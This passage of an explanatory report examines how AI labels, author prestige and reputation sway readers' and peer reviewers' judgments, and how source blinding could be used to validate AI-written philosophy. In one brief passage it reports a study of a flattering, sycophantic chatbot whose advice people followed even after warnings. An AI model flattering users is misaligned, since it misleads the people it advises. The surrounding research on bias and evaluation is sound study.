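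Other experiments do find that people rate the same AI text lower when it is labelled as AI-written than when it is labelled as human-written. In the third study of *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it. No group rated the advice without a label, so the human label could have raised ratings rather than the AI label lowering them.

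### When readers only suspect an AI

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test*, used readers' guesses about the source instead of labels. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two older OpenAI models. Another 230 people guessed who had written each answer, earning five cents for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with its judgment and justification. In emotionally charged dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, these readers agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones. But in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI.

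This looks like a label effect that hides a preference for the AI's work, but readers' beliefs about who wrote each answer were not randomly assigned, so disagreement may have come first. A reader who finds an answer cold or wrong may conclude that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues consider a similar explanation, in which people who agree with an answer credit it to a human to avoid the discomfort of siding with a machine.

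There is good evidence that people infer human authorship from liking a work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or AI, then named a favourite. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their favourite, a picture was 22 percentage points more likely to be judged human if it was that person's favourite. This held for both AI and human pictures. People chose their favourites after judging the pictures, so their beliefs about who made them could have shaped their liking. But the paper also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing whether a human or AI wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale made a guess of "human" 11.5 percentage points more likely.

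Readers' suspicions can't replace randomly assigned labels as a test for prejudice, because readers may suspect an AI wrote an argument after finding a flaw in it. If philosophers on a panel rate an argument poorly and say they suspected an AI, organisers shouldn't raise the rating to compensate for prejudice.

### Judging the author, the text and the conclusion

The experiments with assigned labels still seem to conflict. *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship* (Proksch, Schühle and colleagues, 2024) found large effects. Its 164 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, each read six 200-word texts, three on moral topics and three on technology. ChatGPT wrote all six, but the researchers randomly attributed each to ChatGPT or a human. The human label raised ratings of the author's competence by 0.95 standard deviations, ratings of the text's quality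 by 0.39, and readers' willingness to submit the text as their own coursework by 0.57.

By contrast, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that an AI label made almost no difference to persuasion. In 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the message as the work of an expert AI model, labeled it as the work of a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label and 0.1 points more than those who saw no label, and neither difference was statistically significant.

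Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Readers who rate competence are judging the author, so they should use what they know about the author. Whether a policy is a good idea depends on the considerations in the message, which readers can weigh without knowing who supplied them. Ratings of the text fall somewhere between the two. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023), Böhm and colleagues found that a ChatGPT label lowered ratings of the author's competence more than ratings of the advice. The trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues fit this pattern, since ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as a moral advisor's.

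*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a label that identified a chatbot as an AI. Almost 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it, but it did not change how persuasive the chatbot was, and the results ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points out of 100. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI label also made no significant difference to what 2,610 participants thought of a flattering chatbot. Explicit warnings about its flattery lowered their opinion of it but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. In both experiments, though, many people without a label probably realised they were talking to a chatbot.

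The type of outcome doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Gallegos and colleagues also found no label effect on ratings of accuracy, which are judgments of the text. Their label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust. Proksch and colleagues showed every participant both labels and made them confirm the author after each text, which probably drew more attention to authorship. Some participants may also have refused to submit a ChatGPT text as coursework because it felt like cheating, even though they were told to ignore legal consequences.

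The finding on persuasion is also uncertain. The results of Gallegos and colleagues are compatible with the AI label reducing the messages' effect by as much as 2.9 points compared with the human label, or nearly a third of their average effect. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

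It isn't obvious which of these outcomes a philosopher's endorsement most resembles. Coming to believe the conclusion is a change of view, which labels seem to affect least. But an endorsement is also something a philosopher says to colleagues, which makes it more like recommending the advice or handing in the text. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people who knew that ChatGPT had written the advice gave weaker recommendations to follow it. A philosopher might be convinced by an AI's argument but hesitate to support it publicly, or might praise it to seem open-minded. Organisers should therefore ask whether the philosopher would defend the position in print, as well as asking about the argument and its conclusion.

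### Labels and bad arguments

An AI label is a more serious problem if it makes readers worse at telling good arguments from bad than if it shifts every rating by the same amount, which would be fairly simple to deal with. This is because the likelihood ratio of an endorsement depends on how much more likely readers are to endorse a good argument than a bad one.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, randomly assigned 505 Americans to different authorship labels and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope or an appeal to tradition. Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Fallacious ones scored 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. A label saying that a human had written the comment with AI assistance had almost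 the same effect as the human label.

The human label therefore cut the gap between the ratings of sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5, while the AI label left it almost unchanged. Readers who thought a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, and Nahar and colleagues suspect that these readers relied more on rules of thumb. Organisers couldn't restore the gap by subtracting a constant from the rating of every human-labelled comment. Subtracting 0.8 points, for example, would lower the fallacious comments to about 2.5 and the sound ones to about 3.0, leaving the gap at 0.5.

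The result suggests that if philosophers came to trust AIs as these readers trusted people, an AI label could make them lenient towards bad arguments while hardly changing their ratings of good ones. Organisers who tested the label only on good arguments would see little effect and conclude that it was harmless.

An AI label impaired readers' judgment in an experiment described by The Debrief, a science and technology news site. When 433 people rated social media posts, mostly about health, the label made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. Judging whether a health claim is true differs from judging whether an argument is fallacious, which may explain why the label did harm here but not in the other experiment. But philosophers have to judge both premises and inferences, so a panel could suffer from either problem.

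Using AI judges would not reliably avoid label effects. The three language models that Nahar and colleagues tested gave much the same ratings under every label. But *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers lowered their ratings of papers when authors declared that AI agents had done the work, though not when they declared that AI had only assisted.

### Which way the bias runs

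Most published effects of AI labels are negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* combines 16 pre-registered experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants, and finds a consistent penalty, which it attributes to the writing seeming less authentic. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI.

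These results may not carry over to philosophy. A poem about grief may mean less to readers if its author never grieved, but an argument about personal identity doesn't obviously lose anything by coming from an author who lacks one. Some people may even consider it an advantage that a machine has no career that depends on the answer.

The direction of the effect also seems to depend on what readers already think of AI. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, randomly labelled short stories for 254 readers and found no average effect. But readers who liked AI more were more willing to recommend stories labelled as AI work, and no more willing to recommend those labelled as human. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people with favourable views of AI likewise lost less trust.

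In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the logic of one AI text and one human text on the same topic. The texts were unlabelled, but about 90% of participants could tell which was which. Those who thought AI was good at reasoning rated its text more highly. This is weaker evidence than an experiment with randomised labels would give, because the study used only one pair of texts, and in its first part participants gave their opinions of AI writing along with their ratings. Reading a text they thought good could have improved their opinion of AI.

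If readers disagree enough about AI, an AI label can greatly change how many of them endorse an argument without changing its average rating. Suppose 20 philosophers would each rate an argument 4.5 out of 7 on its merits, and each endorses any argument they rate 5 or higher. The AI label adds a point for the ten who admire AI and removes a point for the ten who don't. The average stays at 4.5, but the ten admirers now endorse an argument that none of them would have endorsed without the label, so the number of endorsements depends on how many admirers of AI are on the panel.

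Opinions of AI also change over time. Gallegos and colleagues warn that their results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024. Since then an AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a philosopher who might once have looked for nonsense in a text labeled "written by an AI" may now assume that its logic is fine. But opinions of AI don't always improve with its performance. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers became more critical of AI over three years, even as their blind ratings of its texts rose.

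A correction estimated in one year could therefore have the wrong sign in another. In the experiment by Proksch and colleagues, the ChatGPT label lowered the rated quality of moral texts by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. If organisers added 0.30 to every rating of a text labelled as AI work, but the label had since come to raise ratings by 0.20, the corrected ratings would be 0.50 points too high, compared with 0.20 if they had made no correction.

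The measured effect of an AI label also depends on who readers assume wrote the unlabelled text, and that assumption can change. In the Moral Turing Test study, only 2.5% of readers suspected an AI before the researchers mentioned one. In the policy experiment, 31% of the people who saw no label believed an AI had written the message, though the experiment's questions about authorship may have prompted this belief. If readers come to assume that most unlabelled prose is machine-written, they will learn little from the label, and its measured effect will shrink towards zero even if they dislike AI as much as ever.

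Organisers could instead measure the effect on their own panel by randomly telling half the philosophers that an AI wrote the text and telling the others nothing. This avoids lying to anybody, but it needs a lot of philosophers. Detecting a seven-point change like the one in the "Ethicist" study, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes roughly 820 choices in each group. If each philosopher judged five pairs of texts, each group would need at least 165 philosophers. The 17 experts in the Wharton pilot never saw a label, so their answers can't show whether expertise in ethics protects against a label effect.

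## How an author's name changes peer review

Most participants in the labelling experiments were laypeople, and specialists might be harder to sway. The best evidence on specialists comes from peer review, in which journals and conferences ask experts to judge work in their own field. Referees know the authors' names in single-blind review, while neither side knows the other's in double-blind review. Comparing the two can reveal a prestige effect, the change in a rating that an author's fame or institution causes when the text stays the same.

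### Published articles under unknown names

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported resubmitting 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the original authors, who came from prestigious departments, with invented people at invented institutions, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmission, which ended the test for three articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, in many cases because of "serious methodological flaws".

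*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 peer-review experiments, gives several reasons to be cautious about concluding that famous names had got the articles published in the first place. Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their original authors' names, and these journals rejected about 80% of all submissions. If each article had an 80% chance of rejection, there would be a 44% chance that the journals rejected at least eight of the nine.

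But articles that had already passed review should do better than the average submission. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites a computer science conference that put some papers through two parallel reviews. Its results suggest that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers that the first had accepted. At those rates, at least eight of nine papers would be rejected between 0.2% and 9% of the time, so bad luck alone is a weak explanation.

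More than the names had changed, though. The articles had aged, so their references may have looked dated. Some referees may have recognised an article and rejected it without saying why. The Tri-Valley Center also doesn't sound like a university, even a minor one, so referees may have reacted to an odd institution rather than to the lack of a famous one.

Peters and Ceci planned to resubmit rejected articles under the names of well-known authors in the second half of their study. They never ran it, because editors detected resubmissions in the first half and institutions intervened. The second half would have been more relevant to validation than the first, since endorsement is weak evidence of quality if a well-known name can get bad work accepted.

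### Computer scientists who could and couldn't see the names

Tomkins and colleagues ran a controlled experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups and assigned two reviewers from each group to each of 500 papers. Only one group could see who the authors were.

The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether names mattered among papers of equal quality. A famous author, meaning one with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications overall, multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63. An affiliation with a top university multiplied them by 1.58, and one with a top technology company by 2.10. If a reviewer would otherwise have a 30% chance of recommending a paper, a famous author would raise that chance to 41% and a top company to 47%.

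These figures may be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, show that the method can lead researchers to find a bias where none exists, because blind scores are a noisy measure of quality. Suppose half of famous authors' papers are good, compared with a fifth of everyone else's, and every reviewer recommends 70% of good papers and 30% of bad ones, whoever wrote them. Among the papers that one blind reviewer recommends, 70% of the famous authors' papers are good, but only 37% of the others. A second reviewer therefore recommends 58% of these famous authors' papers and 45% of the others. The odds differ by a factor of 1.7, about as much as Tomkins and colleagues found for famous authors.

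In simulations without any bias, the test could raise a false alarm more than half the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time. Stelmakh and colleagues did not try to establish whether the bias at WSDM was real. Bidding is a further difficulty, because reviewers who could see the names favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some may have bid for a paper because they already liked the author's earlier work.

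### One finance paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues avoided having to measure quality by using a single manuscript. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or neither.

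The main comparison used 313 reviewers whose invitations had not mentioned an author, so the name could not have affected their decision to take part.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

If acceptance or minor revision counts as an endorsement, about two of 20 such reviewers would endorse the paper under Inoua's name, five with no name and twelve under Smith's. Recruiting more reviewers would not correct this, because the name would influence their verdicts too.

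Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the conclusions better and the figures and tables were more appropriate, though they could have judged both without knowing who wrote the paper. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature raises ratings of others. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, since the reviewers were anonymous to the authors. The name's effect did not detectably depend on how often other researchers had cited the reviewer, so experience did not seem to help.

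The contrast between the two authors was extreme, and one manuscript can't show whether a famous name makes reviewers worse at telling good papers from bad ones; the researchers would have needed at least one bad paper as well. A 2016 orthopaedics trial described by Tomkins and colleagues comes a little closer. It used a fabricated study and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers who completed a report, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. The reviewers had no way of knowing that the study was invented, but seeing the names still led them to give it credit it didn't deserve.

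### Smaller effects and null results

Later trials suggest that the effect is usually smaller. The largest, which Charles Fox and colleagues published in 2023, randomly assigned 1,432 manuscripts at the journal *Functional Ecology* to single-blind or double-blind review. Boudreau reports that hiding the names lowered scores on average, most of all for authors from countries where incomes are high or people speak English well. This is consistent with a prestige effect, although country is only a rough measure of prestige.

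In PLOS's *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, Hilda Bastian is less confident. She could not find a pre-registered plan for the trial, all three of its authors were editors of the journal, and they followed manuscripts only as far as the first decision. In the first two years, 53% of the reviewers who weren't told the authors' names guessed whose work they were reading. Bastian lists ten randomised trials of naming authors and says that most showed no effect. Several, however, measured the quality of the referees' reports rather than their verdicts on the papers.

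In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) had 530 conference submissions reviewed both with and without author names. Reviewers who could see the names favoured submissions with more senior coauthors, by about a fifth of a standard deviation per academic rank. But only 40% of the submissions rated highest under one system were also among the highest-rated under the other, largely because individual reviewers disagreed so much. Pleskac told UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) that variability between reviewers was "by far the biggest effect we measured".

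Rebecca Blank's experiment, published in 1991, covered about 1,500 manuscripts submitted to the *American Economic Review*. The journal accepted 14.1% under single-blind review and 10.6% under double-blind review. Authors at the top five departments did about equally well under both systems. Those at departments ranked 6 to 50 seemed to lose most when the journal hid their names, but most of these estimates were imprecise.

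So expertise doesn't reliably protect reviewers from the influence of an author's name, but other famous authors may not gain as much as Smith did. The effect probably depends on how famous the author is and how hard the work is to judge.

### Whether a name is evidence

A reviewer who gives weight to a name may be reasoning well, because nobody can observe a paper's true quality at the time of review, and people who have done good work before are more likely to do it again. Boudreau notes that people once saw the use of such information as a merit of peer review, and that some fellowships still judge the person rather than a project. Tomkins and colleagues allow that names may help reviewers make better judgments overall, though reviewers then score equally good papers differently.

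This is a good defence of using names to decide what to publish or believe, but a much weaker one of using them in a verdict that is supposed to add to what the author's record already shows. Suppose 30% of an unknown author's positions and 70% of a famous author's are true. A referee judges whether the argument for each position is strong, middling or weak. Arguments are strong for 60% of true positions and 10% of false ones, and middling for 30% of each. The referee endorses any position that seems at least two-thirds likely to be true.

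An unknown author needs a strong argument to reach that standard, but a famous author can reach it with a middling one.

| Author | Endorsed if true | Endorsed if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| Famous, name shown | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 84% |
| Famous, name hidden, strong argument required | 60% | 10% | 6 | 93% |

The referee applies the same rational standard in the first two rows. As in the reliability dilemma, the famous author's better record makes the positions the referee endorses more likely to be true but makes the endorsement weaker evidence. In the last row, the referee judges the famous author's work without seeing the name, and readers then take the record into account themselves. Readers get better evidence this way, because the record counts only once and the referee is stricter. However, the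 author loses some endorsements of true positions.

If names helped reviewers as much as the defence suggests, single-blind scores should predict later success better than double-blind ones. Pleskac and colleagues checked this. According to Boudreau, neither kind of score predicted the quality of the accepted talks. Both were somewhat related to whether a submission was eventually published, but neither predicted publication better than the other. These outcomes are noisy, so the study may have missed a small advantage.

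The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. Few answers in philosophy can be checked, so a philosopher's reputation consists mostly of other philosophers' past approval. If earlier reviewers were influenced by the philosopher's name, a reviewer who relies on that reputation may be repeating their mistake.

### A philosopher who did not exist

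Smith had decades of achievement behind his name, but a name can also carry authority without any. Around the start of 2025, the Italian press Tlon published *Hypnocracy: Trump, Musk, and the New Architecture of Reality*, supposedly by the Hong Kong philosopher Jianwei Xun. The book argues that power now works less by suppressing the truth than by multiplying stories until people have nothing fixed to judge them by. Capra (2026) says in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* that the book was an immediate bestseller, translations followed, and everybody wanted to interview the author.

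Xun did not exist. The book listed Andrea Colamedici, an essayist and co-founder of Tlon, as its translator, but he had produced it with two AI systems. *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* (Limón, 2025), a report for the Spanish newspaper El País, describes the biography Colamedici invented, in which Xun was a philosopher and media theorist who worked on technology and collective consciousness. An online profile added a background in political philosophy at "Dublin University" and years of advising global institutions.

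On 14 February 2025, Gianluca Misuraca, an executive in technology diplomacy, introduced the idea of hypnocracy at a round table on AI and democracy in Cannes. Cecilia Danesi, a researcher who attended, also explored the book's ideas. El País covered the discussion in an article on 26 March. Sabina Minardi of the Italian magazine L'Espresso had repeatedly tried to interview Xun, and eventually discovered that he did not exist. El País then withdrew its article. Xun's website now describes him as a "distributed philosophical entity" and presents the deception as an experiment in how stories shape reality.

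Emilio Carelli, the director of L'Espresso, asked whether it mattered that AI had helped write the book if its theses were correct, or had at least started an intense debate that academics had joined. The debate and the citations show that people engaged with the book, but both could have happened even if every thesis in it were false.

In *Authored Intelligence*, Cooley suggests how the name might have worked. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, Cooley argues that an author's name acts like a brand, which readers use to decide in advance what to expect from a work and how to interpret it. Xun had no earlier books, so the biography had to set these expectations. People who then discussed the book lent it some of their own authority. Someone who heard about hypnocracy from a conference speaker and then from El País might have counted two endorsements, but the newspaper had taken the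 idea from the conference, and neither the speaker nor the newspaper had noticed that the author was invented.

The case does not show that Xun's name caused the book's success. Nobody published the same text under the names of Colamedici and two AI systems for comparison. The subject was timely, and readers may have liked the argument. An openly AI-assisted book about manipulation might even have done better, as a novelty. There may also have been other invented philosophers whose books nobody noticed. The criticism that followed the exposure does not settle the question either, because readers who had judged the argument entirely on its merits could still resent the deception.

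It is also unclear how much of the philosophy came from AI. A commenter on Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* argued that Colamedici was simply the author, writing under a pseudonym with the help of AI tools. Victor Mair, who wrote the post, had already said that AI's participation made Xun different from a pseudonym. If the commenter is right, the book's reception is evidence about Colamedici's ideas more than about AI's ability to do philosophy.

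A comparison like that of Huber and colleagues would have been more informative. Colamedici could have sent the same chapter to three randomly chosen groups of philosophers, giving the first Xun's biography, the second a truthful account of the chapter's origin, and the third no information about the author.

### When the famous author is an AI model

These experiments all used human authors, but the name of a leading AI model could affect readers in much the same way. Readers learn more from it than from the label "AI". A philosopher who thinks little of AI in general may still trust a model on ethics because it is known for its mathematics, which would be a halo effect.

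A model's name may also be a poor guide to its record. Developers often keep a name when they release a new version, so a reputation earned by one system can pass to another that reasons differently. If a model's name makes reviewers lenient, they may be lenient towards thousands of arguments, because a model can produce far more philosophy than any person.

Organisers could measure this by sending philosophers the same argument under the name of a leading model, the name of an obscure one or no name. If the famous name had as large an effect as Smith's, about 27 philosophers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between that name and none. If the effect were half as large, each group would need about 107. The invitations should not name the model, because philosophers who volunteer to assess a famous one might be unusually keen on it or unusually keen to find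 fault. In the finance experiment, 39% of those who replied accepted an invitation that named Smith, compared with 29% for Inoua, and the reviewers who knowingly agreed to assess Inoua's work judged it more mildly than those who learned the name later.

Philosophers' approval could help sell an AI model, so the developer of a famous model has a reason to keep its name on the work, while a less well-known competitor might prefer anonymity. Human authors seem to behave this way. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examines 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher began encouraging authors to hide their identities, and finds that more prestigious first authors were less likely to do so. Letting developers choose whether to name their models could therefore leave the name visible where it is most likely to affect the verdict.

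Telling philosophers about the developer's interest may not be enough to correct for it. In a 2019 trial that Boudreau describes, Leslie John and colleagues randomly varied whether reviewers learned of authors' conflicts of interest. The reviewers said that such conflicts mattered and that they could adjust for them, but disclosure made no detectable difference to their ratings.

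## Assessing philosophy without knowing its source

If reviewers can't correct for what they know about an author, organisers can try to hide the text's source from them. Source blinding should prevent label and prestige effects and some deference, since reviewers can't rely on an AI's good record without knowing that the AI wrote the text. But deleting the author's name is rarely enough, because the writing itself may reveal the source.

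### Picking out Daniel Dennett

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now very old. The researchers trained the model further on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher best known for his work on the mind. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as free will, God and the self, then collected four answers to each from the model.

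Experts on Dennett's work picked his answer from the five answers about half the time. The researchers had expected about 80%, and guessing would have given 20%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, while ordinary participants, who were asked to identify the answer by an "actual human philosopher", were close to chance.

To remove clues to the source, the researchers discarded machine answers more than five words shorter than Dennett's and standardised the quotation marks. They never selected answers for their quality. For one question, they needed 22 attempts to get four usable answers.

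The experiment treats experts' difficulty in telling the model's answers from Dennett's as an indirect sign of quality. That is reasonable for measuring how far language models had come by 2022, but it has little to do with whether the answers were right. A model that had learned Dennett's mistakes would fool experts on his work as easily as one that had learned his insights. To validate an AI's position, organisers have to ask experts about the argument itself, and use their guesses about its source only to check whether the blinding worked.

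### Building a blinded comparison

Organisers first have to decide whether they are hiding who had the ideas or who wrote the prose. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) classifies documents by both, which gives four combinations. For example, a philosopher who has a chatbot polish a paper produces human ideas in AI prose, and one who writes up a chatbot's suggestion produces AI ideas in human prose. Validation is mainly about the ideas, so the texts' prose should be as similar as possible.

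The AI and the human writers should answer the same questions; otherwise the AI might get higher marks because its questions were easier. *The expert moat, blind-tested* summarises a study that did this in law. Sixteen professors each answered 40 questions of the kind students bring to office hours, some of which had no single right answer. In nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, the professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time.

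The choice of human authors matters just as much. GPT-4's success in the Moral Turing Test study would have been stronger evidence if it had been compared with moral philosophers instead of introductory students. Published papers are a convenient source of expert writing, but AI may have written some of the recent ones. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran an AI detector on a sample of 11,954 papers published since 2021. If 12% of the supposedly human texts in a comparison came from an AI whose work deserved a 7, and the rest deserved a 6, the human average would be 6.12 and the AI's lead would shrink from 1 point to 0.88. Older papers avoid this problem, but specialists may recognise them and the AI may have trained on them. It is safer to commission new essays from specialists and have them write where they can't consult a chatbot.

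Style can influence markers without their noticing. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, the philosopher Matthew Braham describes marking one question on 49 ethics exams and comparing the results with an AI's marks. He found he had been lenient towards elegant handwriting and harsh towards scrawl. Typing up the scripts would have prevented this, but the influence of fluent prose is harder to remove.

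One method is to have an AI rewrite every text in the same style and format. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study of research proposals on language models. They checked that the rewriting kept the content of the human proposals. In a small test, experts could then tell AI ideas from human ones only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

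Rewriting is riskier in philosophy, where an argument can depend on the difference between "could have done otherwise" and "would have done otherwise". An AI editor might blur such a distinction or fill a gap the author left. The human authors should approve the new versions of their essays, and a philosopher who isn't on the panel should compare the AI's rewritten essays with the originals. If there are enough assessors, organisers could also show half of them the original wording. If the AI's essays did better than the human ones only in the original wording, assessors were probably rewarding the AI's prose, though the rewriting may also have damaged its arguments.

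Some clues to a text's source survive rewriting. A human author may thank an audience in Leeds, cite their own earlier work or mention their children. An AI may refer to its training or cite a book that doesn't exist. Organisers can delete the acknowledgements, but deleting an invented citation would hide a fault in the work. They could instead have someone check every reference and give assessors the results for all the texts in the same form.

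Organisers also need to tell assessors something about who wrote the essays. Assessors who know that half are by an AI may start trying to identify those essays, but if organisers don't mention AI, only some assessors will suspect it. A reasonable compromise is to say that the essays come from several kinds of author, and to ask assessors to guess which kind wrote each one only after all the ratings are final.

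### Measuring whether the blinding worked

Reviewers' guesses about whether a text is AI-generated are informative only if organisers look at the guesses for both AI and human texts. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared AI research proposals with papers from 2026, measures the share of reviews that label a document as AI-generated. A high share for the AI proposals doesn't by itself show that blinding failed, because a reviewer who labelled everything as AI would produce a share of 100%. A more useful measure is the share for AI texts minus the share for human texts, which is 0 if reviewers can't tell the texts apart and 1 if they always can.

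*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports that four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written physics proposals and 72% of human-written ones, so they mislabeled about 28% of the human-written proposals as AI-written. Subtracting this false-positive rate from the 79% detection rate gives 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51.

This gives a rough estimate of how much a label effect could still influence ratings despite blinding. If believing that an AI wrote a text lowers its rating by 0.8 points, the AI proposals lose 0.79 × 0.8 = 0.63 points on average and the human ones lose 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.22. The AI proposals are then at a disadvantage of 0.41 points, about half the 0.8 points they would have lost if honestly labelled. Blinding may therefore still be worthwhile even when it only partly hides the source.

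But the calculation assumes that the guess affected the rating, and the rating may have affected the guess instead. Chen and colleagues found that people tend to credit humans with the poems and pictures they like. Assessors who know nothing about an essay's source might likewise guess "human" whenever they like it and "AI" whenever they don't. If they like 60% of the AI's essays and 40% of the human ones, they will guess "AI" for 40% of the AI's essays and 60% of the human ones, a difference of −0.2. If the AI's essays are worse and the percentages are reversed, the difference is +0.2, which looks like a failure of blinding even though the assessors were responding only to the essays' quality.

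Organisers can make sources harder to guess by running a pilot study in which philosophers other than the assessors guess the sources and explain their guesses. The organisers can then remove clues such as formatting and favourite phrases before the main study. Bad arguments can stay even if they helped people guess, because assessors are supposed to notice them.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants guessing whether a human or an AI had written moral and non-moral justifications did better than chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%. AI systems can be much better at this. In the physics study, the most capable AI reviewers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, correctly identified the source of all 32 proposals. An assessor who asks a chatbot who wrote an essay may therefore undo the blinding. This is a further reason for organisers to supervise the reading, or at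 least to ask assessors afterwards whether they used AI.

### When blind ratings and interviews disagree

Yibo Meng and colleagues studied 16 philosophy scholars and students over three years, collecting blind ratings and yearly interviews. According to *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, the participants first resisted AI, which most of them hardly knew, then accepted it as a tool, and finally questioned whether it could think philosophically at all. They regarded it as a "mirror" rather than a peer.

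Their blind ratings became more favourable to AI over the same period. Weinberg reports that, in the published version of the study, participants credited the AI's answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers, but denied in interviews that AI had any philosophical standing. Meng and colleagues call this a failure to update expectations as the systems improved. The abstract of their earlier preprint, however, lists a lack of originality among the shortcomings participants consistently found in AI.

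The ratings and the interviews don't necessarily conflict. A philosopher can think an answer is excellent and still deny that the system that wrote it understands the question, takes responsibility for the answer or has anything at stake. These were among the interviewees' main complaints, and a well-written anonymous answer wouldn't refute them. But they are mostly irrelevant to validation, because an argument can be sound even if its author doesn't understand it.

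Originality is different because it should show in the text. If participants found the anonymous answers original but said AI in general lacks originality, the blind ratings are probably the better evidence about the answers. But a blind reader can't always tell a new idea from one taken from an obscure paper, and with only 16 participants, a few people's tastes could strongly influence the ratings. An original answer may also be wrong, so the ratings are evidence that AI's philosophical writing impressed these readers, not that its positions were correct.

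### What happened when people tried the ideas

Blind ratings can also be premature. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, more than 100 researchers wrote or reviewed proposals. The AI and the humans worked on the same topics with the same template, and reviewers rated the proposals without knowing their source. The AI's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the humans'.

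In 2025 the same three researchers published *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, which tested whether the ideas were as good in practice as they had seemed on paper. They randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure the two studies shared, including novelty and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

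The first reviewers may have judged the proposals as well as anyone could have from a page or two, since some weaknesses appear only when someone does the proposed work. *IdeaTaste* therefore asks reviewers to rate each idea's feasibility and chances of success as well as its contribution, though these ratings are still forecasts.

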